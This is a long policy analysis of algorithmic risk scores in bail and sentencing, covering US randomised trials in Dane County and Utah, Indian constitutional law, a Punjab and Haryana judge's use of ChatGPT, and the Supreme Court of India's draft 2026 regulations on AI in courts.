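The simulation shows what could happen if judges obeyed a good model. The economist Ashesh Rambachan later analysed the same data and drew more cautious conclusions, estimating that at least 20 per cent of judges made systematic mistakes and that a model would improve on those decisions. Whether it should replace all the judges' decisions depended on how one weighs jailing people against letting them miss court.

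### Kentucky's judges went back to old habits

Kentucky made risk assessment mandatory for bail decisions in 2011, and the legal scholar Megan Stevenson compared cases before and after the change. In the first months, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to The Intercept (2020). By the start of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared.

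Judges could overrule the tool, and they did so most of the time. A 2018 summary from the American Constitution Society, a network of progressive lawyers, reports that the median judge released only 37 per cent of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. Release without bail rose by 13 percentage points, but the share of this group who got out of jail by any route rose by only 4 points, from 63 to 67 per cent. This is presumably because many of the people whom judges let off paying would have found the money anyway. If judges had always followed the recommendation, the share who got out by any route would have risen by 37 points.

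The way officials present a score also affects judges' decisions. Albright studied Kentucky between 2011 and 2013, when the recommendations changed but the risk predictions did not. Judges' decisions changed with the recommendations. Perhaps judges felt safer releasing someone when they could point to an official recommendation if things went wrong.

In Virginia, which introduced a risk score for sentencing in 2003, judges also relied on it less over time, according to *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026). Judges sometimes chose to be more lenient than the score advised. Youth is a sign of higher risk, but many judges treat it as a reason for a lighter sentence, so following the score strictly would have lengthened young people's sentences relative to others'. Other departures are harder to defend, since judges tended to give Black defendants longer sentences than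 the tool's advice implied.

### The Dane County trial

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of a risk score from the effects of other changes. Dane County, Wisconsin, therefore ran the first randomised trial of a risk score in real bail hearings, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. A clerk numbered each case as it arrived, and the judge received a printout of the PSA scores and recommendation only if the number ended in an even digit (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*).

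The interim analysis covers 1,891 people arrested in the first year. Judges released 705 people in each group on a signed promise, which was 75 per cent of those without the PSA and 74 per cent of those with it. The researchers found only suggestive evidence that the PSA made judges more lenient with women and stricter with high-risk men.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) reanalysed these cases in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* and compared each decision with the PSA's recommendation, including recommendations the judges never saw. Judges departed from the recommendation in 30 per cent of cases when they hadn't seen it and in about 25 per cent when they had. A court that reported "judges follow the score 75 per cent of the time" would therefore greatly exaggerate the score's influence, because most of that agreement would have happened anyway.

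The PSA did not make the judges' decisions more accurate. If judges had followed it automatically, they would have demanded cash needlessly more often, especially from non-white defendants. Llama 3, one of Meta's language models, was also harsher than the judges when the researchers gave it the same facts. They estimate that the best policy would be to show judges the PSA only in the highest-risk cases, and that even this would prevent about one wrong decision in a hundred.

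*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results for the whole trial. Showing judges the PSA moved their decisions modestly towards its recommendations. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, for example, judges released 45 per cent without cash bail when they saw the score and 58 per cent when they didn't. But 28 per cent of people in the PSA group were accused of new crimes, against 27 per cent in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. Missed court dates, days in jail and racial disparities did not differ significantly between the groups either.

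Danser and colleagues offer two likely explanations. The first is that the PSA was poor at separating risky people from safe ones in Dane County, where people with high and low scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates. Studies elsewhere have been more favourable. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, which runs the PSA's website, cites one from Fulton County in which people with higher scores had more missed hearings and arrests. The second explanation is that bail made little difference. The researchers estimate that cash bail would change the behaviour of only about 5 per cent of the people arrested, so even perfect scores could have improved results only slightly.

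### New results from Utah

A second trial, in four Utah counties, shows that the same scores can shift judges' decisions in the opposite direction. Utah's judges decide from the papers, without a hearing, and their decisions were much harsher than the PSA's recommendations. The table compares 9,855 Utah cases with the interim data from Dane County.

| Share of all cases | Dane, no PSA | Dane, PSA | Utah, no PSA | Utah, PSA |
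|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash bail although the PSA favoured release | 9.4% | 7.4% | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| Release although the PSA opposed it | 20.7% | 17.1% | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| All departures | 30.1% | 24.5% | 57.7% | 51.7% |

In Utah, judges who saw the PSA released 23.6 per cent of people without cash bail, compared with 18.3 per cent for judges who didn't. Rearrest rates over two years were about 17 and 16 per cent respectively, a difference too small to show that the extra releases caused more crime. Judges who saw a recommendation to release someone still demanded cash 72 per cent of the time.

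Imai and colleagues use the Utah data to argue that risk scores measure the wrong thing. A score estimates what will happen if a judge releases someone, but not whether cash bail would change it. The researchers divide people into four types. Some would reoffend with or without cash bail, and some would not reoffend in either case. Cash bail would stop others from reoffending, and it would cause the rest to reoffend, for instance because they lost a job while in jail. Two people with the same score may belong to different types, and cash bail prevents reoffending in only one of the four. Whether the PSA improved decisions in Utah also depended on how much harm they assigned to cash bail, with higher values favoring the PSA.

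Both trials covered only a few counties, and the result of such a trial depends on which judges take part. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used the Dane County data to simulate judges with different biases in how they respond to scores, and examined how much those biases would change the measured effect.

Some judges have good reasons to overrule a score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe research on 62 judges in which a minority made better decisions than the algorithm. These judges paid more attention to aggravating circumstances and violence. The judges who did worse than the algorithm were too ready to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of whether someone will misbehave.

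### Which findings carry over to India?

The conflict between fairness measures is mathematical, so it applies in India too. If members of two castes or religions miss court at different rates, an imperfect score can't be calibrated for both groups and also have the same error rates for each.

The accuracy figures don't carry over to India, because its courts often lack the facts that the PSA needs. In Surendranath and Andrew's Delhi study, judges who cited a criminal record rarely noted an actual conviction. Better record-keeping would solve only part of the problem. When trials take years, a man with six pending cases may have no convictions, and the PSA would give him few points for his history. A developer could count accusations instead, but then the score would partly measure how often the police had accused someone. Gaps between states' records would also matter. Utah's software could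 not score people with records from other states that it couldn't read, and the trial left them out.

Long trials would also distort an Indian risk score. If a person has a 2 per cent chance of missing any one hearing, the chance of missing at least one is about 10 per cent over 5 hearings and 55 per cent over 40. A model trained on missed hearings could therefore rate people as risky because their courts are slow. Developers would have to count missed hearings as a share of all hearings, and separate people who fled from people who couldn't afford another day off work.

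The New York gains are the least likely to carry over to India. Kleinberg and colleagues chose a setting where judges are legally required to consider little besides risk. Indian judges must also weigh the gravity of the charge and the strength of the evidence, and under the drugs and anti-terrorism laws these can decide whether bail is granted. Jailing a low-risk person on a serious charge looks like a mistake in New York, but Indian law may require it. Delhi's judges rarely cited flight risk when refusing bail, and the PSA doesn't estimate the risk of tampering with evidence.

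Kentucky's experience is probably more relevant to India. Kentucky judges demanded money less often, but few additional people left jail. In India, a score might persuade a judge to grant bail to someone who then stays in jail because they can't find a surety. A trial of risk scores in India would therefore have to count releases as well as bail orders. The finding about out-of-state addresses is also worth testing, since Indian courts often insist on a local surety.

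Indian judges' response is harder to predict. American judges have mostly ignored risk scores, but their bail lists are usually shorter than Patna's. A judge with only seconds for each case may rely on a score much more. Fear of blame could add to this, because a nervous judge might use a low score to defend granting bail, and a high score would make granting it feel even riskier.

Dane County's method would be easy for Indian courts to copy because they already number every case. Courts could also use random assignment to test tools that predict nothing about the accused. For example, a state could introduce alerts about prisoners still in jail after a bail order, starting them in different districts in random order. It could then compare how quickly prisoners were released in districts with and without the alerts.

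## Should algorithms help decide bail and sentences in India?

People disagree over whether judges in India should see an algorithm's prediction before deciding bail, but hardly anyone wants software to make the decision. Constitutional law gives strong grounds for rejecting a score that is secret or that binds the judge. It probably allows a public score that the judge is free to ignore, and the main objection to such a score is the lack of evidence that it would help.

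### The case for assistance

Supporters of using algorithms first point to how unevenly judges decide now. In Delhi, some judges granted nearly every bail application in theft cases while others refused most of them, so a person's freedom may depend on which judge hears the case. People also wait a long time. Srivastava and colleagues, who built the IBPS bail predictor, found a median of 100 days between arrest and judgment in the 42,654 High Court cases for which they had both dates. A low risk score might also reassure judges who fear blame for granting bail, and a model's consistency is easier to test than a judge's.

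Srivastava and colleagues want their system to "complement human judgment rather than replace it". It currently handles only English judgments in cases with one accused, but many Indian cases involve several, and judges write many bail orders in regional languages.

The most detailed proposal comes from three economists, Bhupatiraju, Chen and Joshi (2020), in *The Promise of Machine Learning for the Courts of India*. They decline to recommend automating bail applications, because complex models are hard to interpret and can repeat past biases. Instead, they suggest showing judges three things:

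- a prediction of what this judge would normally do, based on the judge's own past decisions and only on facts the law allows a judge to consider
- a prediction of what other judges would do
- a warning when the model expects the judge to make a mistake

The judge could ask for the reasons behind a warning and then ignore it. A later article, *The Process of Machine Learning for the Courts of India* (Bhupatiraju and Chen, 2021), proposes alerts about bias at the moment of decision. Judges may need such help partly because irrelevant things affect them. Bhupatiraju and colleagues cite research finding that American asylum judges were two percentage points more likely to refuse a claim if they had granted the previous one.

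Each kind of help has a weakness. A prediction based on the judge's own record would alert a usually fair judge to an uncharacteristic decision, but a judge who refuses bail in 70 per cent of theft cases would usually see "refuse" and feel reassured. A comparison with other judges would show that this judge is stricter, but not who is right. To warn of mistakes, a developer has to define a mistake, which is difficult when nobody knows what the people in jail would have done if released on bail.

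Predictions would also do little to shorten the wait for bail. South Asia Monitor's *Why India with its huge backlog of unresolved cases needs robo judges* goes further than most advocates by calling for robot judges, partly on the grounds that the Supreme Court sits for only 193 days a year and AI could work year-round. But much of the delay in bail cases comes before the hearing, while the application waits for a date or the police fetch the case diary, so a faster decision at the hearing would save only minutes.

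The best evidence for algorithms comes from American bail decisions, where *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. This suggests that the largest gains come when judges follow the score, which creates a dilemma for those who want algorithms only to advise. Scores usually had little effect where American judges were free to ignore them. A binding score might achieve more, but the legal objections to it are much stronger.

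### Personal liberty and fair procedure

Article 21 of the Constitution forbids the state from taking away anyone's life or liberty except by a procedure established by law. Since *Maneka Gandhi v. Union of India* (1978), the Supreme Court has required that procedure to be fair, just and reasonable.

In *Solving for Scale*, a chapter published by the court research group DAKSH, Pookkatt, Modi and Srivastava ask whether an opaque model can meet this standard. A judge might rely on a wrong or biased prediction, and the accused might never learn how the tool reached it. Yet they conclude that judges may use a prediction as one observation among others, provided it does not determine the result and the judge explains any reliance on it.

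They draw this compromise from two American sentencing cases, *State v. Loomis* and *People v. Younglove*. In *Younglove*, a Michigan appeals court allowed the use of COMPAS in 2019 because the score was only one factor in the sentence. These rulings do not bind Indian courts. The distinction between one factor and the deciding factor is also hard to enforce, especially in a bail hearing that lasts thirty seconds.

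A binding score faces a simpler problem under the words "established by law", since no Indian statute provides for one. An advisory score is easier to defend because the judge still decides under existing law. Article 21 also gives some support to the case for using scores. In *Hussainara Khatoon v. State of Bihar* (1979), the Supreme Court held that it includes the right to a speedy trial, which makes long waits in jail a constitutional problem too.

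### Equality

Article 14 guarantees equality before the law. When the state sorts people into groups, the courts ask whether the grouping has a clear basis and a rational connection to a legitimate purpose. Since *E. P. Royappa v. State of Tamil Nadu* in the 1970s, the Supreme Court has also treated arbitrary state action as a denial of equality. Article 15 bars the state from discriminating on grounds such as religion, caste and sex.

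A risk score sorts people into groups, so it needs that rational connection. The connection would be hard to show for a model that predicts little better than chance, like the ones trained on Pennsylvania data, or for one that rates people as dangerous because the police make more arrests in their neighbourhood.

Supporters of these tools can reply that the present system is also arbitrary, since two people with the same charge and record can get opposite results from two judges. Article 14 therefore doesn't rule out every tool. But someone would have to show that a tool treats groups fairly, which is much harder when the model is secret.

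### Reasons

Indian judges are supposed to explain their decisions. In *Mahipal v. Rajesh Kumar* (2019), the Supreme Court set aside a grant of bail because the High Court had given no real reasons. The Supreme Court said that stock phrases such as "on the facts and circumstances of the case" were not enough.

Writing "the score was high" in a bail order is no better than using those phrases, because it doesn't explain why this person might flee. A prediction of how judges would rule is worse still, because "judges usually refuse people like this" leaves out why they refuse. IBPS also generates reasons, but they may not describe how the model reached its answer, and a busy judge could paste them into an order.

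This objection applies to any score, secret or public, that replaces reasons. It is much weaker against a public checklist that points the judge to facts, such as two missed hearings, that the judge can discuss in the order. Some bail orders already give no specific reason, so a good checklist might improve them.

### The right to answer the evidence

A fair hearing also requires that people can see and answer the material against them. In *P. Chidambaram v. Directorate of Enforcement* (2019), a bail case, the Supreme Court warned that courts would undermine a fair trial if they routinely based findings on documents the prosecution had handed over in a sealed cover. A secret formula has a similar effect, because the accused can check the facts that went into it but not how it used them.

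One remedy is for the court to give the accused the score, the facts behind it and the weight of each fact, with time to respond. This may not be enough for a prisoner who left school early and has a lawyer with dozens of other clients. Muralidharan and Savulescu argue more generally that disclosing an algorithm's inner workings is not the best way to make its decisions fair and open to challenge.

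This argument counts most against the least intrusive tool, the private alerts that Bhupatiraju and colleagues propose. The alerts would leave the judge in full control, but if only the judge sees them, the accused can't respond. A warning that granting bail would be a mistake could change the result without either lawyer knowing. Courts could avoid this by showing the alerts to both sides, though judges might then be less willing to use them.

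### Individual assessment

Pookkatt and colleagues also report the complaint, which Loomis made too, that predictive tools treat the accused as statistics rather than individuals.

Judges generalise too. In *Hussainara Khatoon*, the Supreme Court listed factors that show whether someone has roots in the community and is therefore less likely to flee. They include length of residence, employment, family ties, criminal record and whether a responsible person will vouch for the accused. A judge who expects a man to come back to court because he has a job and children is relying on a generalisation about such men. A score puts numbers on these generalisations and, if it has been tested, the results show how often they are wrong.

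But a judge can learn why a generalisation fails in a particular case. A man without a fixed address may have a sister in court who has housed him for ten years, and a score will leave this out if the model has no field for it. This is a strong argument against a binding score, but a weaker one against an advisory score, as long as the judge has time to listen.

### Privacy and proportionality

In *K. S. Puttaswamy v. Union of India* (2017), nine Supreme Court judges held unanimously that privacy is a fundamental right. The state can intrude on it only under a law, for a legitimate aim and by proportionate means. In its 2018 judgment on Aadhaar, the national identity system, the Court set out steps for testing proportionality. The measure must advance its aim, there should be no less intrusive measure that works equally well, and the benefit must justify the harm.

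A bail score has a legitimate aim, to get people to court and protect witnesses, but it currently fails or struggles at the other steps. No statute authorises it. Nobody has shown that a score predicts who will flee in India, so it is hard to say that it advances the aim. Less intrusive measures, such as checking prisoners' dates and following up on bail orders, could get some people out of jail without predicting anything about them.

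The last step depends on the data a score uses. A checklist of facts already in the case file adds little intrusion, while a model that uses phone records or a person's neighbourhood adds a lot. Developers would also need records of how thousands of released people behaved, although they could remove the names. Most bail scores would therefore fail the proportionality test today, mainly because the evidence and the legislation are missing. A simple public score could pass if a good trial supported it and a clear statute authorised it.

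### The judge who asked ChatGPT

India's best-known use of AI in a bail case involved no score. On 27 March 2023, Justice Anoop Chitkara of the Punjab and Haryana High Court refused bail to Jaswinder Singh. The police accused Singh and others of attacking two men with a sharp weapon, killing one and injuring the other so badly that he lost a finger. The judge relied on the cruelty of the attack and on Singh's history, which included two cases of attempted murder, according to The Leaflet's *Bail to a person accused of cruel death?*

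After these reasons, the order has a section headed "Post-Reasoning", in which the judge asked ChatGPT what the law on bail is when the attackers acted with cruelty, "to further assess the worldwide view". The chatbot replied that it depends on the facts and the jurisdiction. It said judges may be less willing to grant bail in such cases, or may set it very high, but that the accused is presumed innocent and may still get bail if they pose no danger or flight risk. The judge then wrote that the reference to ChatGPT was not an opinion on the merits, that the trial court should not consider it, and that it was only meant to give a broader picture.

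In The Tribune, Malik called it perhaps the first decision of its kind in India. Chitkara later told the Thomson Reuters Foundation that he had not relied on ChatGPT to decide. He had wondered whether he was leaning too heavily on his own "consistent view" that unusual cruelty should count against bail, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *AI in the courtroom*. Bhupatiraju and colleagues recommend similar self-checking.

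ChatGPT didn't work well as a check on the judge's reasoning. A Supreme Court advocate writing for SCC Online asked why the judge consulted it at all if he had already decided. The answer emphasized the presumption of innocence and the possibility of bail despite cruelty, so it neither confirmed his reasoning nor changed his mind. It also named no case or country, which made it a poor guide to the "worldwide view". Its remark about very high bail amounts fits the American system better than the Indian one.

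The advocate worries more broadly that judges could decide first and then ask a chatbot to find support. A law clerk could also find such support, and courts have long accepted clerks who summarise facts and research the law. The order itself cites an American case from 1890 about methods of execution to explain what cruelty means, which is weak support that had nothing to do with AI. The advocate also asks whether people have a constitutional right to a decision reasoned by a human being, a question the court avoided by including a disclaimer in the order.

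Dona Mathew and Urvashi Aneja of the research group Digital Futures Lab have warned that AI in courts could threaten judicial independence and cause legal principles to stagnate. Stagnation is a real risk with bail because the Supreme Court has been trying to change what trial judges do, and a model trained on old orders would keep recommending the old practice.

### Can people trust a judge who relies on a model?

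In *Machine learning in bail decisions and judges' trustworthiness*, the philosopher Morin-Martel (2023) argues that the right model would make judges more trustworthy. The argument draws on research suggesting that people in court value fair treatment as well as a good result. Fair treatment includes having a say and facing a judge they can trust.

To protect the accused person's say, Morin-Martel would keep the ordinary hearing and have the model warn the judge only when a decision differed sharply from its risk estimate. The judge would get a warning when about to release someone rated very risky or jail someone rated very safe. A system that warned only about risky releases would put more people in jail.

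On this view, a trustworthy judge needs to be competent and to care that the accused is relying on them. People are bad at combining statistics with vivid impressions, such as a defendant who avoids eye contact. In the New York data, judges released nearly half of the riskiest 1 per cent of defendants, and 56 per cent of those released missed court. A warning could make judges more competent. Accepting it would also show that they know their limits, as a good eye surgeon does by using instruments to reduce human error.

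One objection is that judges would be relying on an algorithm they don't understand. Morin-Martel replies that judges already rely on DNA tests and expert witnesses without fully understanding them. The comparison is imperfect, because a lawyer can cross-examine an expert and a court can punish one who lies. Morin-Martel accepts this and calls for frequent audits of the model by institutions that are accountable for its errors.

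When accuracy and transparency conflict, Morin-Martel would choose accuracy, even if nobody can fully interpret the model. That is difficult to reconcile with the accused person's right under Indian law to answer the evidence. Morin-Martel also cites surveys showing that people distrust algorithms and lose confidence in them faster than in humans after the same mistake.

The larger problem is that the argument depends on a model that accurately predicts the right outcome. The New York model estimated who would miss court, but IBPS estimates what a judge will decide. Its warnings could therefore bring a judge's decisions closer to those of other judges without helping the judge identify who will flee.

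Some philosophers doubt that trust and accuracy are the only concerns. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of the Judiciary*, Tamez and Symons ask how risk tools affect the dignity of judging. For the accused, it probably matters more whether a person who can grant their request has listened to them.

### Sentencing

The case for a predictive model is weaker in sentencing than in bail. A bail decision depends partly on what the accused will do before trial, so a good prediction is relevant, whereas a sentence is mainly a response to what someone has already done. If a judge adds a year because of a risk score, the person serves that year for something they haven't done and may never do. A convicted person has lost the presumption of innocence but can still object to being punished for a predicted act.

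India also has no general sentencing guidelines. For ordinary robbery, for example, a judge can choose any prison term up to ten years. In *Sunita Devi v. State of Bihar* (2024), the Supreme Court asked the central government to consider a comprehensive sentencing policy. If courts used a model trained on past sentences without such a policy, the patterns in those sentences would in effect become the policy.

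Suppose half the judges in a state give two years for a certain kind of robbery and the other half give six. A model that predicts the average will suggest four years, which none of them thought was right. If judges start following the suggestion, the developers will train the next version on many four-year sentences, and four years will look like settled practice even though nobody argued for that length or took responsibility for choosing it.

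By contrast, the Sentencing Council for England and Wales publishes draft guidelines and invites comments before it adopts them. A person who thinks a guideline is too harsh knows whom to criticise. No such body writes a model's norm, and the public may not know that the norm exists.

Pookkatt and colleagues report that Chinese judges already upload files in theft and motor vehicle cases and receive a preliminary judgment from a model trained on 40 million earlier judgments. Such a system may well make sentences more uniform, but if past sentences were too harsh, the new ones will be too.

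Advocates also have a good point about inconsistent sentencing, since a threefold difference in punishment for the same robbery is hard to defend. A searchable database could show a judge the range of sentences in similar cases and the reasons for them, without recommending one. Someone would still have to decide which cases count as similar. If Parliament or the Supreme Court first adopted sentencing guidelines, software could flag sentences that depart from them, and judges could explain why.

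### Where judges stand in 2026

Almost all of India's senior judges say AI should assist judges and never replace them. Justice N. Kotiswar Singh of the Supreme Court said so in June (LiveLaw, *AI Should Assist Judges, Not Replace Human Decision-Making*, 2026). In August, Chief Justice Surya Kant said that AI "may augment judicial reasoning, but it cannot substitute judicial conscience" (The New Indian Express, *AI can augment reasoning but cannot substitute judicial conscience*, 2026). He repeated the point in October (WebIndia123, *AI can assist courts, but cannot replace judges*, 2026). In November, Justice Joymalya Bagchi said AI may enter the courtroom but should not sit in the judge's chair (the Hindi newspaper Jagran, 2026).

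These statements don't settle whether algorithms should help decide bail, because the people who build bail predictors also say they only want to assist. A judge who sees "refused, 85 per cent confidence" before a hearing still makes the decision, but the prediction may influence it.

Justice N. V. Anjaria of the Supreme Court made a more useful distinction in September when he said AI can find patterns across hundreds of cases that people might miss, but can't decide what should happen in an individual case (Prokerala's *AI can assist justice delivery, but cannot be decision-maker* (2026)). On that view, a High Court could use a model to review past bail orders, but not to help decide a new application. At the same event, Gujarat's Chief Justice, Sunita Agarwal, called for rules that separate the tasks AI may do from those reserved for human judgment. The Supreme Court's Draft Regulations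 are an attempt at such rules, and would ban risk scores for bail.

Former Chief Justice D. Y. Chandrachud went further on 28 November, according to Jha, in *Bail can't be based on probability scores*. He set five tests for any AI tool in court:

- humans keep control of judicial decisions
- courts do not use AI probability scores in matters of personal liberty
- litigants learn when a court uses AI in their case
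- the technology reaches people without digital access
- secure systems protect sensitive court data

He said that a tool that fails any one of these tests does not belong in a courtroom. The second test would rule out even an accurate, public and purely advisory AI score, which the constitutional arguments alone probably would not rule out. It is less clear whether the second test applies to a simple checklist like the American PSA.

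Chandrachud would rather have AI take over dull work such as transcription, so that judges have more time to decide. He noted that India has only 15 judges per million people and that a district judge carries about 2,200 cases on average. He also complained that India spends 6.46 rupees per person a year on legal aid, less than the price of a cup of tea (Jagran's *एआई को सौंपें कोर्ट के 'नीरस' काम*). For a prisoner who has never had a lawyer apply for bail, more legal aid would probably help sooner than a better prediction.

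Some supporters of the ban think it is too narrow. In *Supreme Court AI rules*, the physicist and columnist Sahdev (2026) agrees that bail needs human judgment but asks why the same protection shouldn't cover people an algorithm turns down for a job, a loan or a welfare benefit. Sahdev wants a legal "right to a human" who must explain such refusals in person.

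## What would the Supreme Court's draft rules allow and forbid?

The Draft Regulations would let Indian courts use AI for translation, transcription, research and registry work, but would forbid them to use it to score anyone's risk of fleeing or reoffending. They would not rule out AI advice on sentencing. They are less clear about programs that predict bail decisions or only calculate release dates. None of these rules is in force yet, and press reports in late November 2026 still called the text a draft.

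### Earlier policies

Kerala's High Court was the first in India to adopt an AI policy, on 19 July 2025, according to National Law University, Jodhpur's *Recommendation on the Draft Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts* (2026). The policy covers only the district courts that the High Court supervises. Judges there may use AI for research and administrative help but not to reach a decision, and they must review its output. Chambers calls Kerala's approach the most conservative of the High Courts'. The policy forbids using generative AI to draft judgments, requires a person to countersign every AI output, and restricts where the courts' data may be kept.

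Other High Courts have concentrated on using AI tools. Bombay has adopted AI transcription of hearings and a chatbot for litigants, while Gujarat uses predictive software to manage its caseload and steer some disputes towards settlement. Chambers points out that Gujarat's approach barely addresses criminal cases, where people's liberty is at stake.

In November 2025 the Supreme Court's Centre for Research and Planning published a white paper on AI and the judiciary. The Centre accepted AI for administration, translation and legal research under human review, but rejected any system that would replace a judge's own decision. The white paper's advice is not binding, and the Jodhpur university sees the draft rules as an attempt to make it enforceable.

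The Supreme Court's AI Committee, chaired by Justice P. S. Narasimha, wrote the draft. It first gave the public 17 days to comment, then extended the deadline to 15 July after people asked for more time (Supreme Court of India, *Extension of time for submission of views/comments*, 2026).

### What counts as AI?

The Supreme Court of India's draft *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026* would apply to the Supreme Court, the High Courts, and every other court, tribunal and statutory commission that decides cases. They cover judging as well as administrative work, such as listing cases and issuing summonses.

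The rules apply only to AI, so their scope depends on how they define it. Regulation 3 describes AI as a system that "infers, learns, and generates" outputs, such as predictions and recommendations, from data. That suggests a program has to learn to count as AI. But the same sentence gives "algorithms, computational processes, and software" as examples, which could include almost any program. The regulation excludes general-purpose software, unless it has AI built in or depends on AI to work.

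Critics want to change the definition in opposite directions. A study group at Jawaharlal Nehru University (Mishra, Narain and colleagues, in *Comments and Suggestions on the Draft Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence*) would delete the exclusion, because nearly all digital tools now contain some AI. The Jodhpur university would distinguish rule-based software from systems that learn. Its change would help undertrial prisoners more, because it would remove the doubt over programs that only count days in custody.

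### What could courts use AI for?

Regulation 19 lists 11 kinds of permitted use. The table shows the ones that matter most for the backlog, with examples of tools that Indian courts already use or are testing.

| Permitted use | Example | Specific check required |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing proceedings | Adalat AI | A designated officer certifies the transcript |
| Translating judgments and case papers | SUVAS | A person compares it with the original |
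| Research, citation checks and summaries | LegRAA | None |
| Finding defects in new filings | The IIT Madras tool | None |
| Chatbots for litigants | Bombay High Court's chatbot | Human oversight |
| Scheduling and prioritising cases | Gujarat's caseload software | None |

The list also includes removing personal details from judgments before publication, generating notices, helping people with disabilities, and measuring how courts perform. These uses are only examples, so a court could approve others if it recorded its reasons in writing.

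The opening words of regulation 19 make every listed use subject to written approval and to "supervision and verification" by nominated officers. Mishra and colleagues overlook this when they object that the draft requires human oversight for some of these uses but not for research and summaries. Their objection that the draft sets no standard or time limit for the officers' checks is stronger.

Regulation 8 also lets an officer skip verification by writing down a reason. Outputs from administrative tools that the court's AI staff have certified as reliable do not need to be checked individually. The Jodhpur university would delete the first exception and keep the second for clerical work.

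Scheduling is the permitted use that could affect prisoners most. The draft treats it as administrative, but the order in which courts hear bail pleas determines how long each applicant waits in jail. In July 2026, the Supreme Court Advocates-on-Record Association (SCAORA), which represents the lawyers entitled to file cases there, made a similar point about urgent cases. According to LiveLaw, it wants to restrict AI even in administrative work that materially influences a case's outcome.

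Eklavya Dwivedi, an Advocate-on-Record, is more optimistic. Dwivedi told the Supreme Court Observer's *Order in the Digital Court* that software could make listing more transparent, because the Chief Justice alone decides which bench hears which case. The software would rely only on what lawyers wrote in their petitions, though, so Dwivedi suggests that courts may have to penalise lawyers who exaggerate. The draft does not explain how AI listing would fit with the Chief Justice's power.

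Whether listing software is lawful would depend on how it ranks people. A court could rank applicants by time spent in jail, longest first. But ranking them by their chance of getting bail would be outcome prediction, and ranking them by how dangerous they seem would be risk scoring.

### A presumption in favour of AI

Regulation 16 requires every court to "actively seek opportunities to deploy" AI tools that demonstrably improve access to justice, reduce delays or make administration more efficient. The presumption favours adoption "unless proved otherwise". A court that refuses or restricts a tool must give written reasons, and may restrict it no further than the problem requires. Regulation 17, headed "Innovation over Restraint", adds that courts should prefer adoption when all else is equal.

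Mishra and colleagues object that this would make people affected by a tool show that it does harm, when the court should have to show that it is safe. They add that the draft requires reasons for restricting AI but not for adopting it. This is mostly right, although a court would have to give reasons for approving a use outside the regulation 19 list, and every tool would need an assessment of its technical and ethical risks before approval.

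The word "demonstrably" could limit the duty considerably. Without a controlled study showing that AI speeds up Indian judges, a cautious High Court could argue that it has nothing to adopt yet. But the draft sets no standard of evidence, so another High Court could accept a developer's own figures. Mishra and colleagues also note that nobody has published an evaluation of the tools already in use, such as SUVAS and SUPACE, and they want an independent evaluation before courts continue using them. Regulation 41 would require only a check, within a year, that existing tools comply with the rules.

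SCAORA also wants a slower, phased introduction. The Chartered Accountants Association of Surat, whose members file cases in tax tribunals, welcomed the draft's support for innovation, according to TaxGuru.

### What would regulation 20 forbid?

Regulation 20 contains nine prohibitions. Courts could not:

- (a) use personal data to train, test or refine AI without approval
- (b) reach a judicial outcome through an algorithm alone
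- (c) let AI adjudicate or sentence without a human in the loop
- (d) use AI for risk scoring, for any purpose
- (e) use undisclosed, opaque or unexplainable AI where it may materially affect someone's rights or liberty
- (f) use AI to predict or profile the future conduct of parties, accused people, witnesses or lawyers
- (g) use AI to monitor judges, lawyers or litigants continuously, unless a law authorises it
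- (h) accept AI output as independent evidence without full disclosure that AI produced it
- (i) use AI in a way that compromises the secrecy of judges' deliberations or their independence

The draft calls these prohibitions "absolute and non-derogable", meaning no authority could waive them under the regulations. But several contain exceptions. For instance, a court can approve the use of personal data under clause (a), and Parliament can authorise surveillance under clause (g).

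**Decisions by algorithm alone.** Clause (b) forbids reaching an outcome solely through algorithmic decision-making, which the draft defines as any use of an algorithm's output to inform, recommend or make a decision, "whether in whole or in part". A judge who reads a recommendation, briefly considers it and signs the order has arguably complied, because a human made the decision. The Jodhpur university proposes requiring any order that relies on AI to show that the judge independently applied the law to the facts. This would be easier to enforce, because a higher court could check the order for that reasoning.

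Clause (c) would let AI output on sentencing stand as advice, provided the judge evaluates the question independently. Clause (d) would bar software from giving a judge an estimate that a convicted robber has a 70 per cent chance of reoffending, but under clause (c) it could still suggest four years in prison. The draft is therefore strictest about bail and more permissive about sentencing, even though the case for prediction is weaker in sentencing than in bail, where a good prediction would at least be relevant.

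It is also unclear what kind of sentencing tool the other rules would allow. One that relied on the risk of reoffending would break clauses (d) and (f). A model trained on past sentences would avoid that problem, but it works by predicting what judges would do, and regulation 16 forbids "dispute-outcome prediction". Whether its output is lawful might depend on whether the developer calls it a recommended sentence or a predicted one.

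The draft defines risk scoring as giving an individual a number or category that purports to estimate the probability of some future behaviour. Clause (f) is broader because it covers inferences about future conduct even without a score. A chatbot summarising a bail application would be making such an inference if it added that the accused "may try to leave the state".

Together these clauses would also forbid some harmless tools. To reduce delays, a court might want a model that predicts which witnesses are likely to miss a hearing, so that a clerk can phone them. Clause (d) would forbid this model because it gives each witness a probability of future behaviour, which the clause bars "for any purpose". The loss would probably be small, since a court could send reminders to every witness instead.

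**Opaque systems.** Clause (e) could conflict with the list of permitted uses. The draft counts a system as explainable if it can give an ordinary user an understandable account of which factors shaped its output and how much weight each had. Neural translation systems can't meaningfully do this. A mistranslated witness statement could keep someone in jail, so a strict reading of clause (e) would forbid AI translation in criminal cases, even though regulation 19 permits it.

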